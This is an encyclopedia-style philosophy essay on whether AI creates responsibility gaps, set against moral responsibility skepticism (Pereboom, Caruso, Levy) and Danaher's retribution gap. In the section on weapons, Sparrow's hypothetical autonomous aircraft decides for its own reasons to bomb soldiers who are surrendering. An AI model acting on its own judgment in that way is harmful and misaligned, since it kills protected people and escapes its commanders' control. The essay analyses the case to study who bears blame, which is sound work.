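# Moral responsibility skepticism and the AI responsibility gap

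## The responsibility gap and the kind of responsibility that skeptics deny

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be morally responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian at a crossing. The owner was inside but had no part in the steering. The engineers had tested the software carefully, warned buyers about its limits, and could not have known that it would misread this pedestrian. People will want to blame someone, but philosophers of technology have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is to blame in such cases. The much older debate over moral responsibility skepticism bears on this question. Skeptics such as Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny or doubt that anyone ever deserves blame in a certain basic sense, whether or not a machine is involved.

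Two conditions matter most in the car case. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over the conduct that led to it. Under the knowledge condition, she must also have known the relevant facts or had a duty to know them. Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule against it. He is still responsible, because drivers ought to know that rule. The owner of the self-driving car seems to fail the control condition, and the engineers seem to fail the knowledge condition.

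### Machines that go on learning

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the ordinary division of responsibility between maker and user. An operating manual lists what a machine will do in normal use, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, which is people's shared understanding of how candles behave. A man who burns his house down with a normal candle is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

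Some accidents fall outside this scheme even when the machine does not learn. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society covers the cost through taxes or insurance. In a second case, the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and picks its route by comparing new pictures with old ones. This vehicle also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered after landing.

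The example draws on a history of programming in which programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes a conventional program can inspect every line, so she is responsible for every error. With a rule-based expert system, she no longer fixes the order in which the steps run, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores its information in numerical weights that no one can read directly, so she can only test it and observe what it does. With reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and keeps learning while it is in use. Matthias imagines sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower that must adapt when a week-long conference on floor 34 changes the traffic, and adapt back when it ends. Such a system has to try things that fail, so its maker must permit errors instead of eliminating them. Her tests also go out of date because the system keeps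 changing. An operator can't make up for the programmer's loss of control where the machine works too fast to follow or has information that the operator lacks.

Matthias says society must therefore either give up machines of this kind or keep them and face a growing class of harms for which no one is responsible. He considers giving them up unrealistic, since simpler and fully checkable programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated medical diagnosis. He also thinks it would be unjust to blame the makers for these harms, because they lacked sufficient control.

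The weakest step is the inference from "no one could foresee this error" to "no one is responsible for it". Lauwaert and Oimann challenge it with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment and could not have known that a seizure was coming, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. They argue that the owner of a self-driving car is in the same position, because the kinds of accident that can happen are known even though the time and place are not. Matthias has a reply of sorts in a footnote, saying that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against a particular error and so does not answer the question of responsibility.

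The epilepsy case seems to show that a person can be responsible for taking a risk whose outcome she cannot control. It is less clear whether she is then fully responsible for the death, particularly if the risk was small and reasonable. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. On this definition, a gap might remain even if the car's owner bears some responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves accept that harms no one could have foreseen may leave a gap.

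### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine did this for reasons, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

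The programmers are the obvious people to blame, and blaming them is fair if they were negligent. But they may have told the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

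Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with long-range artillery, where whoever gives the order to fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow grants that this works for existing weapons and would still work if autonomy meant only unpredictability. But armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to target better than ordinary bombs, so autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. If the machine really selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence the killing without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer.

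The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow denies that this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that would require us to give it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

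Sparrow then turns to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in war. He holds that fighting justly requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths. Killing people without this, he argues, treats them like vermin and would make prosecuting war crimes pointless. He allows that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to a type of weapon that typically leaves no one responsible. His argument is hardest to resist when an army tries to escape it by decreeing that the commander answers for everything, because the decree is unfair to the officer, and without it the weapon is unfair to the people it kills. Either way, armies should not use the weapon. Requiring a human to approve each strike would only postpone the problem, since combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and the communication links are an easy target.

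Much depends on a comparison with child soldiers. Sparrow thinks that children in combat have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be responsible themselves, and he expects machines to be in the same position. Lauwaert and Oimann draw the opposite lesson, arguing that an officer who arms a child is responsible when the child kills civilians, because he knew what might happen and knew that he could not control it. They are surely right about the officer. But recruiting a child is already a serious wrong, and some of our confidence in blaming him may come from that. Deploying a weapon that distinguishes civilians from fighters better than most soldiers do would not be wrong in the same way, so the comparison does not settle whether whoever deploys it is responsible for the civilians it kills.

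### What the skeptics deny

Both arguments conflate several kinds of responsibility, only some of which skeptics reject. For Matthias, a responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or a proper target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. He also treats moral and legal responsibility as the same for most purposes. Sparrow ties responsibility to punishment, but he adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons.

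The kind of responsibility that skeptics reject is basic desert responsibility. In Pereboom's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) adopts, an agent who has it would deserve blame for a wrong act, or praise for an exemplary one, just because she performed it with an understanding of its moral status, and not because of any good the blame might do or any agreement about how people should treat one another. Caruso and a co-author offer a test in which an all-knowing judge rewards and punishes people after death, when nothing can deter or reform them any more. If it would still be right to treat a murderer worse than a saint, only basic desert could make it right. Skeptics think that no one has basic desert responsibility, or at least that we are never justified in believing that someone does. Pereboom's own version of skepticism,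 hard incompatibilism, is the view that we lack it whether or not determinism is true.

Skeptics can still accept other kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility requires only playing a part in the chain of events that leads to an outcome. A scientist who stumbles because of a fly in her eye and breaks a tube of poison is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. In the same sense, the car, its owner and its engineers are causally responsible for the pedestrian's death. People are answerable for what they did if others can legitimately demand that they explain and justify it. The pedestrian's family can legitimately ask the engineers, "Why did you release the car?" without supposing that anyone deserves to suffer. Pereboom accepts this kind of responsibility.

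Legal liability is also distinct from deserving blame. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay even if no one at the company deserves blame, and criminal law can fail to cover people whom many would like to blame. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that programmers and manufacturers of fully autonomous weapons would usually escape punishment, since they might neither intend nor foresee the crime. Commanders would mostly escape too, because they are liable only if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and neither stopped it nor punished the offender. This argument is about who can be held criminally liable, so it does not settle who deserves blame.

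Matthias set the free will debate aside in a footnote, arguing that society's practical problems in ascribing responsibility stay the same whether or not determinism is true. This is plausible for insurance and compensation, but it holds for blame only if people ordinarily deserve blame, which skeptics dispute.

### Four gaps

If "responsibility" has several senses, there may be several gaps. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four. The last column of the table below applies the skeptics' distinction to them.

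| Gap | What goes missing | Example | Does it concern desert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who is blameworthy, given the need for intention, knowledge or control | An avoidable crash with an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent | Yes |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis | No |
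| Public accountability | Explanations that public bodies owe to citizens | A government that relies on a private firm's software, which outsiders cannot examine | No |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to act on it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI | No |

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Matthias and Sparrow were writing about the first gap, which is the only one about blameworthiness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci defend blame partly because it expresses the moral feelings of people who have been wronged, but also because it strengthens shared norms and discourages bad behaviour. Someone who rejects basic desert could still care about those last two aims. The other three gaps would be just as troubling if no one deserved anything. For example, when a welfare office automates its decisions, discretion passes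 from case managers who met the applicants to programmers and data analysts who never meet them.

Da Silva objects that putting all four under one name invites confusion, because solving one problem may not solve another. For example, software that explains its outputs may help a citizen understand a decision but still leave no one to blame for the harm. The objection is fair, and a good reason to keep desert separate from the rest.

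### Doubts about whether AI adds anything

People who are not skeptics about desert can also doubt that AI has created a new problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, and that an automated car similarly involves a driver, a carmaker, several software firms, other drivers who supply data, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences. Matthias has moved partly toward this view. In a 2023 interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he called the gap a widening "abyss", but he also said that "AI is not our main problem" and complained about large companies escaping rules that bind everyone else.

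In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Fabio Tollon locate the trouble in the theory of responsibility. They go back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On a reading of Strawson that many now follow, *holding* people responsible comes first, and our practices of resentment and gratitude settle who is responsible. Most philosophers before him had supposed that *being* responsible comes first, because a person's capacities, such as control, make it right to blame her.

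Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers on AI by whether they put capacities or practices first. Sparrow and Heather Roff find the necessary capacities missing and conclude that there is a gap. Three others also treat capacities as decisive but doubt that there is a gap. One of them, Johannes Himmelreich, argues that a commander with no control over a particular harm still has control over the risk of it. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices, which can adapt to new technology, and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who puts practices first and also believes in the gap.

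Seven writers is a small sample, and the sorting relies on vocabulary such as "autonomy" and "control". Still, the pattern makes sense, because if our practices largely fix the facts about responsibility, it is hard for those facts to differ from our practices. Psychologists have found that people are quite willing to blame robots, which is awkward for the practice-first view because anyone who holds it must then take seriously the idea that robots are responsible. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether the gap exists. Skeptics, who say that people lack the control that desert requires, seem to belong in the same group as Sparrow.

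Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues more directly that the AI gap reduces either to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what, or to the question whether groups can be responsible agents. A 2024 conference abstract by Llorca Albareda, also titled *Uncovering the Gap*, sets out the steps. The supposed gap depends on a failure of control by agents, so we must first settle what sort of agent an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as we would a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent without responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, only the people around it can be responsible, which brings back the problem of many hands.

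Group cases without any AI illustrate both options. Da Silva describes a three-member committee that will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority agrees on each of three questions. Each question gets a majority, but every member votes no on at least one and so opposes the cut. Each member can deny responsibility for the result, and some philosophers conclude that the committee itself must be responsible. The standard example of the problem of many hands is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after failures by crew, managers and designers, killing nearly 200 people.

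How much is achieved by reducing the AI gap to the problem of many hands depends on how one reads the ferry case. Lauwaert and Oimann think that several people were responsible for the disaster and that the difficulty was finding out who they were and how responsible each was. They count a case as a true gap only if no one is responsible, so on their reading the reduction implies that the AI gap was never a gap. Da Silva, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, counts the ferry as a possible gap because the individual faults may not add up to responsibility in proportion to the deaths. The AI gap is then real but familiar. Llorca Albareda does allow that AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as vast training databases and the criteria used in training, and a larger reach, because these systems are so numerous and widespread.

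## The argument that no one deserves blame, and whether it makes the gap ordinary

Even if the AI gap is only the problem of many hands, the case of the self-driving car still seems to differ from a simple murder case, because the murderer deserves blame. Skeptics deny that he does. If they are right, the car's owner and engineers are in the same position as everyone else, at least when it comes to deserving blame.

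Pereboom set out hard incompatibilism in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revised it in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). He argues by elimination. Compatibilists hold that people can deserve blame even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians about free will hold that people can deserve blame because earlier causes don't determine all their choices. Pereboom rejects compatibilism and each main version of libertarianism, which leaves skepticism.

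Pereboom argues that whether people deserve blame depends on whether they are the source of their actions in the right way, not on whether they could have done otherwise, as is commonly thought. *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Caruso's summary of the 2014 book, retells the case of Joe, who is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Joe could refrain only if he first paid a certain amount of attention to moral reasons, which he is able to do. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him cheat if he ever paid that much attention. He never does, and he cheats without any help from the device. Joe seems blameworthy, although he had no way of avoiding blame that he could have known about.

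### Professor Plum

The argument against compatibilism uses four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for personal gain. In all of them Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists propose. The killing is in character, because he is often selfish. His desire to kill is not irresistible, and it is a desire he wants to act on. He is reasons-responsive, so he would have refrained if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also control his conduct by moral reasons, and usually does when his selfish reasons are weak. Only the origin of the decision varies:

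1. Neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain by radio press a button just before he starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, and in his present circumstances the programming guarantees his decision.
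3. Plum's community trained him to reason in the same way before he was old enough to do anything about it, with the same result.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens in the universe, including his decision.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum does not deserve blame when the scientists press the button. He then argues that it can't matter whether they interfered a few seconds or forty years earlier, or whether a community shaped him instead. It also doesn't matter, he argues, that nobody intended the outcome in the ordinary case, because Plum would be no more to blame if a machine that had formed by chance had produced the same states in his brain. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all these verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. In that case, an ordinary murderer in a deterministic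 universe doesn't deserve blame either.

Compatibilists can reply in two ways. A hard-line reply accepts that the cases are alike and denies that manipulation excuses Plum. Michael McKenna defends a cautious version. He argues that it is not clear that the ordinary Plum is blameless, so if the cases are alike, it is not clear that the manipulated Plum is blameless either. Pereboom answers that McKenna treats an open question as closed. Someone who is undecided about determinism should be willing to learn from other cases, and the manipulation case may change her mind. Caruso also notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many people find the hard-line conclusion incredible.

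Philosophers who give a soft-line reply look for a difference between the cases. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, is inclined to think that the button excuses Plum but that programming at birth does not. On the theory he developed with Mark Ravizza, responsible people act from a reasons-responsive mechanism that is their own. They make it their own by coming to see themselves, on the basis of evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets of attitudes such as resentment. The button replaces Plum's own way of reasoning with another. Programming at birth only gives him starting dispositions, which everyone gets from somewhere. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that a directly manipulated Plum is not exercising intentional agency at all.

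In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom replies by making the manipulation as slight as he can. A bad smell can lead people to judge others harshly, and disappointing news can lead them to behave badly, but their reasoning is still their own. In his example, scientists can increase Plum's egoism in measured units, and the 15 units they add are just enough to guarantee that he kills White. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the scientists would have needed 16 units, and he would have spared her. So the urge was not irresistible, and Plum's ordinary reasoning was still at work. Pereboom stipulates that the scientists' equipment can't produce more than 15 units, because the case would be unlike ordinary determinism if they would have added more when needed.

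The revision has a drawback, because the more the button's effect resembles that of a bad smell, the easier it is to think that Plum deserves some blame. Pereboom sees that intuitions may waver here, and he can only remind readers that the scientists correctly calculated what 15 units would do. He also grants that his argument is "not rationally coercive", since a compatibilist with different intuitions about Plum need not be irrational. He seems right that the four cases do not refute compatibilism, though they do make it harder to hold.

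### Choices that nothing determines

Libertarians about free will reply that earlier causes do not determine all our choices. Their most popular theory says that events such as desires and beliefs cause these choices without guaranteeing them. Mark Balaguer, who defends the theory, gives the example of Ralph, a man deciding whether to leave Mayberry for New York. Ralph wants to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, but he also wants to stay, marry Robbi Anna and manage a local restaurant. His reasons are evenly balanced, so the probability that he decides to leave is about one half.

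Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, argues that Ralph then lacks the control that desert requires. Ralph's desires and beliefs leave it open which decision occurs, and according to the theory, only such events have any causal influence. The agent therefore disappears in the sense that nothing about Ralph settles which decision occurs, where settling it means determining the outcome and making the difference to it.

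Balaguer imagines God replaying Ralph's decision a hundred times. Ralph would move to New York in about fifty of the replays, but he would make the choice himself in every one, and Balaguer thinks that is all the control anyone could want. Randolph Clarke suggests that Ralph settles the matter by making the decision. Pereboom replies that settling is an exercise of control, that control is causal on this theory, and that a decision does not cause itself to occur. This dispute depends heavily on the notion of settling, which is the main target of Mele's critique in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (2024). Someone who shares Balaguer's modest idea of control will not think anything is missing.

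Other libertarians say that free decisions have no causes. Pereboom answers that these accounts either bring causation back under another name or fail to explain the control they set out to explain.

He is more generous to agent causation, the view that a person, and not merely events inside her, causes her decisions without anything determining her to do so. He accepts that this would give people enough control to deserve blame, but he argues that it does not fit physics. If the physical parts of a large class of possible actions each have a probability of 0.32 under the laws of nature, we should expect about 3,200 of every 10,000 such actions to occur. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if free agents, settling each case for themselves, kept to that rate. Deterministic laws raise the same problem, because free choices would have to match the laws' predictions exactly. This part of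 the argument rests on evidence about the physical world, so better evidence could overturn it.

Caruso's encyclopedia entry adds the philosopher Neil Levy's argument from luck, which applies whether or not determinism is true. Levy distinguishes two kinds of luck. Present luck influences a decision around the time a person makes it, for example through her mood or what catches her attention. Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions she decides with. Levy argues that every morally significant act depends on one or both, and that each rules out responsibility. On his account, people cannot "undo the effects of luck with more luck" by working on their characters, because how they do so depends on the traits they already have or on luck at the time.

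Ignorance can be a matter of luck too. Caruso imagines leaving his daughter at a friend's house and forgetting to mention her peanut allergy. He texts a warning to the other parent, but his phone has no signal. The parent serves a snack with peanut butter, and the child nearly dies. The parent is blameless because she did not know about the allergy, and in many similar situations the message would have arrived. Levy thinks that blameless ignorance is much more common than philosophers suppose. If so, engineers who could not have foreseen a crash have an excuse that many ordinary wrongdoers share. The weak point of the argument from luck is the claim that constitutive luck rules out desert. Compatibilists deny something very close to this claim, so they are unlikely to accept it unless the argument about Plum has already persuaded them.

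### From skepticism to machines

Call a harm a desert gap if someone seems to deserve blame for it but no one does. The inference from skepticism to AI then runs as follows:

1. No one ever has basic desert responsibility.
2. So every harm for which someone seems to deserve blame is a desert gap, whether or not a machine was involved.
3. Some of the harms that AI systems cause are harms for which someone seems to deserve blame.
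4. So these harms are desert gaps, but so are ordinary murders, and AI adds no new kind of case.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only as secure as its first premise. If compatibilism is true, a murderer can deserve blame while careful engineers do not, so the contrast is real. Someone who gives skepticism a one in three chance should still think the contrast is probably real. Some skeptics claim only that we are never justified in believing that anyone deserves blame. Their claim implies that we can't justifiably say AI differs from murder in this respect, but not that it doesn't differ.

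If skepticism is true, murder may even leave a larger gap, on Da Silva's definition, than an accident with a carefully tested car. Intuitively, far more blame is appropriate after a deliberate killing than after such an accident, so if no one deserves any blame, the shortfall is greater for the killing.

The inference is only about desert. It doesn't show that the engineers can explain what their car did, that anyone will compensate the pedestrian's family, or that the next crash is less likely. It also doesn't show that the engineers and the murderer are alike in every way. The murderer knew what he was doing and could respond to reasons against it, which can matter a great deal for how others should treat him, even if he doesn't deserve to suffer.

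Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Gogoshin says that people debating AI have ignored the long tradition of skepticism, and argues that AI does not make our situation "significantly new or worse" with respect to moral responsibility. Gogoshin adopts the skeptics' criticisms of blame but not their claim that desert is incompatible with a scientific picture of the world. On this view, our practices of blame are already badly flawed, and AI does not threaten what makes responsibility valuable. Gogoshin accepts that AI leaves responsibility gaps but denies that they are unique to AI. A compatibilist could agree with all of this, which makes the position harder to dismiss than the numbered inference, but it also means that Gogoshin has to show how much harm blame does and what could replace it.

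### Sparrow's premise about war

Sparrow argued that armies must not use autonomous weapons because fighting justly requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths. Suppose that bearing responsibility means deserving blame if the killing was wrong. If skeptics are right that no one can deserve blame, then no army has ever met this requirement, and it rules out fighting with rifles as firmly as fighting with autonomous aircraft. A pacifist might welcome that conclusion, but it gives no reason to single out the aircraft. The conclusion should not be attributed to Sparrow or to any skeptic.

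The premise might instead require only accountability, meaning that someone must be able to explain the killing, justify it and answer for it before an inquiry. Skeptics can accept this, and it fits Sparrow's remark about what grieving relatives are entitled to know. But Sparrow would then have to show that no one can give an adequate account of why the aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers, not just that punishing the officer would be unfair. The officer can explain why he sent the aircraft, but perhaps not why it chose that target. Whether anyone else can depends on what the aircraft recorded and whether investigators can understand it. An autonomous weapon might fail this test, but some designs would do better than others, so this version of the argument supports a ban less directly than the original.

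### Designed machines and programmed people

The Plum who was programmed at birth resembles a machine, and some philosophers excuse machines for the same reason that Pereboom excuses Plum. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that even a robot with all the usual capacities of a moral agent would not be responsible, because its history of being engineered undermines its autonomy. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares design to covert manipulation. If someone secretly tampers with a man's mind so that he can conceive only of harming a third person, the man acts on his own desires but is not to blame. Designers similarly fix the beliefs and desires a machine acts on, because otherwise they could not be sure that it would serve their purpose.

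Courtenage assumes that normal adults are responsible, and Pereboom's argument challenges this assumption. If Plum's programming excuses him only because it determines his decision through factors beyond his control, then heredity, upbringing and the laws of nature would excuse the machine's designers too.

Courtenage's replies to objections make it harder to limit the argument to machines. Some people suggest that a machine with a random element is free. Courtenage replies that a person who rolls a die to decide what to do has chosen to rely on the die, whereas a machine follows its random element because it was designed to. Others suggest that a machine could free itself by rewriting its own code. Courtenage replies that it would choose every revision on the basis of its original design. This second reply closely resembles Galen Strawson's argument that no human can be ultimately responsible.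 Strawson argues that to be responsible for how she acts, a person would have to be responsible for her character. She would therefore have to have chosen her character using principles that she had also chosen, and so on without end. If this kind of regress shows that a machine cannot free itself by rewriting its code, it is hard to see why it would not show the same about a person who tries to reform herself.

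Courtenage holds companies responsible, although people design them too, because a company's human members have free will that its design does not control. Skeptics would reject that step. Courtenage also allows that a machine could be responsible if its design were weak enough, and imagines a robot that has only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself and must learn the rest. Perhaps ordinary adults are like this robot, because their parents and teachers influence them without fixing what they will do. This is the best reply Courtenage could give, but it works only if responsibility depends on how strongly other people influence us. Pereboom thinks it does not, because in a deterministic universe the past as a whole fixes what a person does, however gently her parents raised her.

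Fischer's soft-line reply supports the opposite conclusion. If Plum can be responsible despite his programming, having a designer does not by itself excuse a machine. To be responsible, the machine would still need to be reasons-responsive and to have come to see itself, on good evidence, as a fair target of blame. An artificial agent that met those conditions might fill the gap itself. Courtenage treats AI as a special case, excusing machines but not people. Pereboom and Fischer, for opposite reasons, give no special weight to whether an agent was designed.

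### An argument from reinforcement learning

In a talk in May 2026, Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, gave a more precise account of what a designed agent cannot do. The talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, was part of *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at UMass Amherst. A reinforcement learning agent has a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes and so sets the agent's ultimate aims. The agent learns from experience to predict the total reward that will follow each action. This prediction is the action's value, and the agent learns to choose the actions with the highest values.

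Suppose the reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it does not know which path leads to the cheese. But if its predictions are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese. Now replace the cheese with a harmful outcome and the grapes with a good one. An agent with this bad reward function can do good only through ignorance or error. As it learns to predict better, it causes the harm more reliably. It can't learn to prefer the good outcome, because it measures improvement by the reward function itself. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not morally responsible for the harm it does.

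One might object that an agent could learn a better reward function. Sripada replies that the agent would need a higher-order reward function to choose between the candidates, and that this function would have to come from something other than the agent. A more ambitious objection is that an agent's only goal could be to do whatever morality requires. Such an agent might start with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit, ask whether it could will this as a universal law, and give the principle up. Sripada answers that an agent whose goal is to do whatever its selfish interests require could follow the same moral reasoning to the same conclusion and have no motive to act on it.

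The second answer shows less than the first. It shows that the selfish agent is stuck, but the moral agent can criticise and revise its principles. It is still troubling that neither agent chose its starting point, which is Levy's point about constitutive luck.

Sripada says that the argument needs no assumption about determinism, the distant past or an endless chain of earlier choices. It still relies on the intuition that an agent who cannot knowingly act against its deepest aims does not deserve blame for pursuing them. Compatibilists can reply that we do not usually think less of a kind person because she could never bring herself to be cruel. A hard-line compatibilist will add that a thoroughly cruel person is no less blameworthy because she could never bring herself to be kind. The argument also fits some machines better than others. A language model trained with reinforcement learning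 does not usually use its reward function after training, and it may have acquired aims that the function never specified, though it did not choose those aims either.

Sripada says it is an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learning agents. He finds it plausible that they are, citing work that uses reinforcement learning to explain how people make choices, direct their attention and control their impulses. Human rewards can be more sophisticated than cheese. For example, a fan can come to care about the Detroit Lions for the team's own sake, but an inborn liking for company and athletic displays made this possible.

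The same picture of the mind has led others to reject incompatibilism. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats courts as a way for a society of learning agents to work out which behaviour to discourage, and concludes that responsibility must be forward-looking. Skeptics can accept forward-looking responsibility, so the disagreement is less about whether anyone has basic desert than about whether responsibility depends on it.

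How this argument affects the AI gap depends largely on whether people are reinforcement learning agents. If they are, and Sripada's argument is sound, the engineers who built a harmful machine deserve no more blame than the machine does. If they are not, his argument removes blame only from the machine, and the engineers are still judged by ordinary standards of control and knowledge. Matthias found the gap by applying those standards.

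## What is lost when no one can be blamed for harm by a machine

When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, many people will want someone to suffer for it, whatever philosophers conclude about desert. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), asks what will happen to that desire if no one can fairly be punished. His main concern is retribution rather than compensation, which lawmakers can arrange by making manufacturers pay without proof of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. Retribution is harder to arrange, because retributivists think it right to punish people only if, and only as much as, they deserve it.

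### Danaher's retribution gap

The argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, either that agent or someone responsible for it. Many philosophers of law think they are right to do so.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such harms.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
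5. If people look for someone who deserves punishment and there is no such person, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will produce a retribution gap.

To support the first premise, Danaher cites research showing that people readily see agency behind movement and that they punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match punishments to the offender's culpability, even when they say they favour deterrence. The second premise can hold even if each robot is safer than the human it replaces, because robots will cause more deaths than they do now if they take over enough driving and factory work.

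The fourth premise is the most contentious. Danaher understands retributive blame as requiring intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. He doubts that robots have the necessary beliefs and intentions. The makers of a learning robot typically neither intend nor recklessly risk what it does, and a large team shares any remaining blame, so no one deserves a punishment proportionate to a death. Danaher allows exceptions, claiming only that fair targets for blame will become harder to find as robots become more autonomous.

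A retributivist might object to the fifth premise by arguing that nothing has gone wrong, because no one who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts that this follows from retributivism, but he worries about what people will do when they can't satisfy their desire for retribution. They may find scapegoats, or companies may supply them. People may lose trust in the law, and even turn to vigilantism, if courts keep telling them that no one is to blame. Finally, opponents of retributive punishment may get a better hearing for their alternatives. This last consequence is a danger only to retributivists, and Danaher presents it as an opportunity for everyone else.

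Governments could try to close the gap by making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns against this by citing the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think his punishment was unjust, and a similar rule for managers could produce the same kind of injustice.

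If skeptics are right, something like the fourth premise is true of every crime, since even murderers don't deserve to suffer. But a court that jails a murderer usually satisfies the public's desire for retribution, whether or not he deserves it. In Danaher's cases, even retributivists agree that there is no one to punish, so the desire goes unsatisfied. Skepticism therefore does not remove Danaher's practical worry. If skeptics persuaded the courts, the same frustration might spread to ordinary crimes.

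### Where the desire to punish comes from

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that our retributive intuitions are poor evidence that retribution is right. He adapts an argument about anger by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. An angry person feels that punishment is worth carrying out whatever its results. But anger probably evolved because it had benefits, such as deterring people from harming or cheating one another. Evolution would then have given us this feeling whether or not punishment has any value apart from its results, so the feeling is not evidence that it does.

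As Kraaijeveld recognises, this argument removes some of the evidence for retributivism without refuting it. It may also undermine beliefs we have good reason to keep. Our conviction that pain is bad probably has an evolutionary explanation too, and few people would give it up for that reason. Anyone who uses the argument against retribution has to explain why it doesn't also apply to that conviction. If the argument succeeds, it applies to ordinary crimes as well as to harm by robots, which skeptics should welcome.

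Danaher's worry, however, is largely about what people will do. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Afterwards, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to another company, Waymo, and were a different model with different backup drivers. Kraaijeveld can't be certain that the attackers wanted revenge, but he thinks the case illustrates scapegoating. People who slash tyres in anger probably aren't relying on a theory about how much intuitions count as evidence, so refuting the theory won't stop them.

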